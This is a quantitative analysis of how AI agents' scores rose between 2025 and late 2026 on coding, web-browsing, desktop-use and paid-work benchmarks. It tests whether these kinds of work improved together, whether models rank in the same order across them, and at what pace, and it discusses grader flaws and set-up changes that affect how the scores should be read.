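1. Write down the family, the comparison group, the period and the smallest change that would count before looking at the scores.
2. Use the same period for every family and, where possible, the same models.
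3. Compare a single line with two joined lines and with a line that has a one-off jump. Report an interval for the ratio of the slopes.
4. Repeat the fit with other starting dates, without the newest model, and without each developer in turn.
5. Simulate data with no change of pace, using as many models as the family really has, and count the false alarms. Adjust for the number of families tested.
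6. Test the difference between the families itself. A clear acceleration in coding and an unclear one in desktop use do not show that the two differ.
7. Look for the same change on tasks that other people designed and graded by another method.
8. Publish a prediction, with an interval, for the next few models, and wait for their scores.

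## Applying the tests to the coding, browser, desktop and paid-work records

The best scores in all four kinds of work rose between mid-2025 and November 2026. It is much less clear whether they rose at the same pace, and the answer depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates its release to 9 November. The model more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects but only tied with an older model on terminal tasks.

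### The record

Most of the published results can't be used in a like-for-like series. For each benchmark, the table shows results from a period with one scoring rule and set-ups as similar as the record allows.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Latest score | Evaluator | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 74.9%, August 2025 | 95.0%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Developers, Vals AI | Under an hour for most tasks |
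| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 89 | 73.9%, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 80.5%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Terminal-Bench | — |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 44.5%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 64.8%, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Terminal-Bench | — |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 54.9%, GPT-5, August 2025 | 90.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | — |
| WebArena | 812 | 14.4%, GPT-4, 2023 | 74.3%, WebTactix with DeepSeek v3.2, by June 2026 | Different teams | 78.2% |
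| OSWorld, repaired | 361 | Almost 70%, late 2025 | 83.5%, Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Various | 72.4%, on the unrepaired tasks |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 108 | 18.2%, Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | XLANG Lab, leaderboard | Median of 1.6 hours per task |
| GDPval | 1,320 | One date only | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | OpenAI | Average of 7 hours per task |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | CAIS and Scale AI | Median of 11.5 hours per project |

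The dates are the models' release dates where these are known. Several rows need a warning.

**SWE-bench Verified.** Digital Applied (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 of the 500 tasks, and says Vals AI independently measured the same score. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks. Even if Fable 5 passed all 418 others, it must also have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones, perhaps some by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement. The rise from about 81% to 95% is therefore weak evidence of better programming.

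Terminal-Bench 2.1 has the longest record of scores from a single harness, while scores on version 4.0 are further from the maximum. When the maintainers regraded the same tasks for version 4.1, Opus 5.5's score rose from 64.8% to 65.8%. Snorkel AI also lists Fable 5.2 at 65.8%. Copilot Fusion leads that list at 71.2%, but the list doesn't show which model it uses, so it can't be included in a series of models.

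**BrowseComp.** The two scores come from OpenAI's own launch reports, which Steel collects. Software that condenses or discards old material during a long search can change a score by more than the 11 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GLM-4.7 scored 52.0% without such context management and 67.5% with it. Running several agents in parallel adds a few more points, and raised Opus 4.8's score from 84.3% to 88.5%. The table uses OpenAI's single-agent scores, but the tools around the model may have improved between the two launches.

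The top systems on WebArena come from small teams with specialised harnesses. The leading one uses DeepSeek v3.2, which scored only 51.4% on BrowseComp, far behind the best models. The rise in WebArena scores therefore reflects what people can build for these websites, and is a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

On OSWorld 2.0, Steel ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first with 62.6%, while Snorkel AI ranks Opus 5 first with a strict score of 44.3%. The 62.6% is probably a partial score, since Opus 4.8 already had 54.8% on the partial measure. Putting both numbers in one chart would give the wrong order of the models.

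**Remote Labor Index (RLI).** *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best of the first agents completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. The evaluators later changed the set-up so much that a new series has to start in mid-2026. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Under the new set-up, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents get up to 24 hours, $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5), a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work until it has no more objections or the budget runs out. No model on the leaderboard has a score under both set-ups, so the effect of the change is unknown.

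Scale Labs says that only 230 private projects count towards the scores, yet every published score matches a whole number of projects out of 240. The first leader completed 6, Fable 5 completed 38, and Fable 5.2 completed 99. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* first reported 16.1% for Fable 5, which differs from the current 15.8% by less than one project. Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reported Fable 5.2's 41.3% from the 10 November leaderboard.

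### Whether each series rises

In the table, the smallest gain distinguishable from chance is 1.96 times one model's standard error, the approximation for models tested on the same tasks.

| Series | Gain in points | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 |
| BrowseComp | 35.5 | 2.5 |
| WebArena | 59.9 | 3.4 |
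| OSWorld, repaired | about 14 | 4.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 26.1 | 8.7 |
| Remote Labor Index, new set-up | 25.4 | 5.7 |

Seven of the eight gains are large enough to pass the test. The exception, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has few tasks, and its scores were already high when the series began. The same coding family passes easily on version 4.0, so the exception is no reason to doubt that terminal agents improved.

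Chance could explain the early rise in RLI's record. Between October 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the record went from 6 projects to 10. That gain of 1.7 points is about one standard error, so news reports at the time could reasonably have called it either progress or no progress.

GDPval can't be tested this way because *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares scores from a single date. The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the model's work to a person's or called a tie. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with newer models, but its AI judge compares the models only with one another, so those scores can't extend the series.

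The evidence for a common rise is therefore strong in coding, web research and desktop use. If RLI represents paid work, the evidence is strong there too.

### Whether the models rank in the same order

The ideal comparison would test five or more models of one generation on all four kinds of work, but the record contains no such comparison. Of the seven models below, all released between February and June 2026, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have comparable scores in every column. The Terminal-Bench scores are from company harnesses, except for GLM-5.1's, which is from Claude Code.

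| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Rank | BrowseComp | Rank | d² | OSWorld 2.0, strict | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 1 | 88.0% | 1 | 0 | — | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.2% | 2 | 84.4% | 4 | 4 | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 3 | 84.3% | 5 | 4 | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 4 | 84.7% | 3 | 1 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9% | 5 | 79.3% | 6.5 | 2.25 | 18.2% | — |
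| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% | 6 | 85.9% | 2 | 16 | — | — |
| GLM-5.1 | 58.6% | 7 | 79.3% | 6.5 | 0.25 | — | — |

The squared differences add up to 27.5, so the rank correlation between terminal work and web research is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 27.5/(7 × 48) = 0.51

Two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation this high about one time in eight. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is second on web research and sixth on terminal work, the correlation is 0.81. Three of the BrowseComp scores are within 0.4 points of one another, so their order is practically random. The seven models' scores fit a strong common ranking about as well as a weak one.

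The desktop scores are fewer but suggest a real difference. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4 points on terminal tasks, which is about one standard error, and trails it by almost 8 on OSWorld 2.0, which is about two. Burnham found the same pattern in older data, where Claude models were better at desktop work than their general ability would suggest, but one model from each company is too few to confirm it.

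Models from a wider range of dates give a much higher correlation, for the wrong reason. Here are seven models with scores on both BrowseComp and RLI, numbered from the newest to the oldest:

| Model | Release order | BrowseComp | Rank | RLI | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 88.0% | 1 | 15.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 84.3% | 3 | 8.3% | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84.4% | 2 | 6.3% | 3 |
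| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 83.7% | 4 | 4.2% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 65.8% | 5 | 2.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 59.2% | 6 | 1.3% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 54.9% | 7 | 1.7% | 6 |

The correlation between the two benchmarks is 1 − 6 × 4/(7 × 48), or 0.93. Each benchmark also has a correlation of 0.96 with release order. Removing the part that goes with release order leaves

(0.929 − 0.964 × 0.964)/(1 − 0.964²) = −0.02

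The correlation of 0.93 between web research and freelance work disappears once release date is accounted for. Newer models were better at both almost without exception, so the data contain hardly any cases that could separate a shared ability from the passage of time. The three newest models also had the more generous RLI set-up, which strengthens the link between RLI scores and release date. The result therefore doesn't show that web research and freelance work draw on unrelated abilities.

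The ranking of the autumn 2026 models changes with the kind of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is the best model in computer use, browsing, software engineering and professional work. Two months later, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gave scores for three rivals on a coding benchmark, FrontierSWE v2, and a business-workflow benchmark, AutomationBench. On coding, Fable 5.2 came first (69.9%), followed by Astra (65.5%) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (61.2%). Carbon, last on coding, came first on business workflows (53.9%), ahead of Fable 5.2 (51.4%) and Astra (41.4%). Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a correlation between the two benchmarks would mean little here.

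### How fast the scores rose

The rates below use only scores that leave room for improvement. The coding and paid-work rates start with Fable 5 (9 June 2026) and are given for two end points, Opus 5.5 (22 September) and Fable 5.2 (9 November). The margins cover chance error in the choice of tasks, at 95% confidence, and exclude any effect of changed set-ups.

| Series | Scores | Gain in logits | Years | Logits per year |
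|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, to September | 44.5% → 64.8% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 2.9 ± 1.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, to November | 44.5% → 64.8% | 0.83 | 0.42 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |
| BrowseComp | 54.9% → 90.4% | 2.05 | 0.88 | 2.3 ± 0.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 18.2% → 44.3% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 4.7 ± 1.6 |
| Remote Labor Index, to September | 15.8% → 21.3% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |
| Remote Labor Index, to November | 15.8% → 41.3% | 1.32 | 0.42 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |

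(The second row takes one point off Fable 5.2's 65.8%, because that is how far the regrading for version 4.1 moved Opus 5.5.)

Nobody has put the slopes of these four benchmarks on a common scale, so these numbers are not growth rates of capability. OSWorld 2.0's strict scoring can also turn a small gain in reliability into a large gain in score. If Steel's 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial score, then the partial score rose from GPT-5.5's 49.5% at about 3 logits a year, well below the 4.7 in the table.

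Rates also differ within the browsing family. Scores on WebArena rose by about 2.8 logits in roughly three years, or about one logit a year, which is less than half the rate on BrowseComp. The result of comparing browsing with desktop use therefore depends on which browsing benchmark is used.

The Center for AI Safety says that the RLI score doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. The arithmetic is right, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or about four doublings, in a little over a year. But the evaluators changed the set-up halfway through, and a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it reaches the maximum.

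#### A tie on one benchmark and a doubling on another

Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 avoids much of the problem of benchmarks having different slopes. Fable 5.2 scored 0.96 logits higher than Opus 5.5 on RLI (41.3% against 21.3%), but both scored 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Different slopes can't explain identical scores in the middle of a benchmark's range.

If scores on Terminal-Bench had also risen by 0.96 logits, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 83%, 17 points higher than it did. Chance could hide part of a gain on 66 tasks, but a gap of about 11 points would have been enough to distinguish from chance. Scores had also risen faster on Terminal-Bench than on the other benchmark between June and September, which was a reason to expect an even larger gain.

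There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The improvement was mainly visual.** RLI consists largely of design, video and architecture. Anthropic mentions improved vision in Fable 5.2, and Hindustan Times reports that its score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot was 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Over the same step, FrontierSWE v2 went from 56.3% to only 69.9%.
- **The evaluators spent more on it.** Fable 5 had three times the default budget. If Fable 5.2 kept that advantage over Opus 5.5, money could explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because Fable 5.1 belongs to the same expensive line and scored only 17.9%.
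- **RLI suits this model particularly well.** Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional workflows. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives Opus 5.5 43.4%. The gap of 3.5 points on 122 tasks is less than one standard error.

The visual explanation fits the most results, but the evidence for it comes largely from scores that Anthropic published itself. If it is right, RLI's jump reflects progress in visual work more than progress in paid work in general.

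### Desktop use after the human baseline

Desktop agents started far behind. The best model in the original OSWorld paper completed about 12% of the tasks in 2024, and METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for desktop tasks than for software tasks. By the spring of 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and Steel lists Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, at 85.4%. Both scores are well above the students' 72.4%.

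The students worked on the tasks as first published, while the models worked on the versions repaired in July 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the students failed because of ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and a lack of motivation on difficult ones. The repairs would have helped people too, and if they had removed the cause of a third of the students' failures, the human baseline would now be about 82%, almost equal to Opus 4.8's score.

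Some graders still fail correct work and pass bad work. One task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the grading script also requires noon on both days, which the instruction doesn't mention. In another, the user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big. The script only checks that the agent has zoomed out, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% zoom passes. Because about 10% of tasks have serious errors, a score a few points above or below the baseline doesn't mean much.

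The date when agents pass a benchmark's human baseline is weak evidence of relative progress. On WebArena, the best system is still about 4 points below the human score of 78.2%, although agents have passed the human baseline on OSWorld, a newer benchmark. The more likely reason is that specialised systems built on cheaper models lead WebArena, not that agents are worse at using websites than a whole desktop. WebArena's human baseline is also uncertain, because the OSWorld paper reports a human score of 88% on a sample of the same tasks.

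Comparing the levels of coding and desktop scores doesn't settle whether desktop use has caught up either. For Opus 4.8, the pairs look remarkably alike:

| | Coding | Desktop use |
|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark | 88.6% (SWE-bench Verified) | 83.5% (OSWorld) |
| Newer benchmark | 23.6% (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 20.6% (OSWorld 2.0, strict) |

Designers in both fields aim for tasks just beyond current models, so scores can be similar even if one kind of work is much harder for agents than the other. Similar scores therefore don't show that desktop use is now only slightly behind.

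Desktop agents have clearly become good at short, ordinary tasks, where they now match or beat people who are new to the programs. On workflows that take a skilled person an hour or two, the best listed agent still fails more often than it succeeds. The fast rise on OSWorld 2.0 covers only three months and one company's models, and the November list has no entry for Opus 5.5, Astra or Fable 5.2. This record is too short to show that desktop use is improving faster than coding.

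### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index looked so different

In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed about 4% of RLI's projects. Both benchmarks claim to represent economically valuable work. Brand and Burnham compare them with a third, APEX-Agents, which consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law:

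| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Source of tasks | Written by experts, made hard for models | Written by experts | Completed freelance projects |
| Typical output | Text answer | Office documents | Images, video, 3D models, audio |
| Grader | AI model with a checklist | Human experts | Human experts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

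#### Task length

Task length doesn't explain the scores on all three paid-work benchmarks. RLI's projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, which could explain RLI's lower score, but APEX-Agents has by far the shortest tasks and its score is also well below GDPval's.

Results within RLI are more direct evidence about the effect of project length. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the freelancers and found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly with human time. Models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. If agents do no worse on RLI's longest projects than on its shortest, length can't account for much of a 70-point gap.

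The long hours may also make the projects seem more demanding than they are. Brand and Burnham attribute the hours to fiddly details in multimedia work, such as a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, which took 60 hours. Clients paid about $600 for an average project, and two hours of an experienced lawyer's time could cost more.

#### Scoring

The two benchmarks have similar scoring rules, although their scores are far apart. In both, experts compare the agent's files with a professional's, and ties count in the agent's favour. Counting only outright wins would lower GPT-5.2 Pro's GDPval score from 74% to 60%, but most of the gap between the benchmarks would remain.

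A more lenient grader wouldn't close the gap either. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it until it agreed with people on older models, then applied it to two newer ones. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. Even those inflated scores are far below 74%. The judge matched people on the older models but gave the newer ones two to three times the human scores, so a chart based on it would have shown sudden progress that human graders didn't see. It still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90.

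Scale Labs reports that RLI's human evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. This is a weak check when almost every project fails, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Agreement on the projects that at least one evaluator passed would be more informative, and it matters more now that the best agent passes 41%.

#### The agents' tools

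Short time limits and poor tools lowered RLI's first scores. Brand and Burnham say that the early agents had one hour in total and little relevant software. Photoshop and Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some of them used, and the command-line harness steered agents towards a separate video generator that often garbled text. Even with a longer time limit and more software, Claude Opus 4.5 completed only 9 of the 240 projects.

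Better tools can matter a lot in office work too. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that Astra scored 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in building financial models. The same doubling would have raised RLI's best score in February from 4% to 8%.

#### The work itself

The remaining factor, the content of the tasks, explains the most. GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, and each comes with the information needed to do it. Over half depend on web research, and about 5% require forecasts or analyses of a period that has since passed, so a model can look up what happened. Most RLI projects require an agent to produce visual or audio work and check it by looking or listening.

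The failures fit this account. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects it analysed, missing or truncated files in 35.7%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that changes between views. A project could have several faults. One project required a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. The early successes also fit, since they included report writing and data retrieval, which are typical of the work in GDPval.

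So the February gap mostly reflected a real difference in difficulty between document and multimedia work, and poor tools widened it somewhat. Brand and Burnham expected RLI to be the slowest of the three to saturate, but nine months later its best score was ten times as high.

A human professional wouldn't be expected to score 100% on either RLI or GDPval. Suppose a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, redid every RLI project. If evaluators called 20% of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, the second freelancer would match or beat the first on 60% of projects. On that assumption, Fable 5.2's 41.3% on RLI is closer to professional quality than a comparison with 100% suggests, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval was already above the 60% level, for self-contained tasks with clean instructions.

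### Leaving out one family at a time

Scores still rise together whichever kinds of work are left out, because each kind has at least one series whose gain is well outside its error. The ranking comparison, however, depends on browsing. Without it, no two kinds of work share more than three models from the same generation in the table, which is too few for a useful correlation.

For pace, an analyst might accept a common rate if the largest is at most 1.5 times the smallest. Using BrowseComp for browsing and OSWorld 2.0 for desktop use, the ratios are:

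| Families included | Series end in September | Series end in November |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Without coding | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Without browsing | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Without desktop use | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Without paid work | 2.0 | 2.4 |

None of the combinations passes, but the reason depends on the end point. With the September end point, paid work is the slowest of the four and desktop use the fastest. With the November end point, coding is the slowest, and a single model has moved paid work up to second fastest.

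Leaving out desktop use lowers the November ratio to 1.6, close to the limit. Paid work and coding differ by 1.1 logits a year, about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain it. Paid work and browsing differ by slightly more than two standard errors, but their periods barely overlap and the BrowseComp scores may partly reflect better search tools. With only coding, browsing and paid work, we could not confidently reject equal rates in logits. That would not establish equal growth in capability, because the slopes are unknown.

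The choice of benchmark within a family matters as much as the choice of families. If WebArena replaces BrowseComp, browsing becomes the slowest of the four families, at about one logit a year. If GDPval replaces RLI, paid work has a high score but no measured rate, and the late surge disappears from the comparison.
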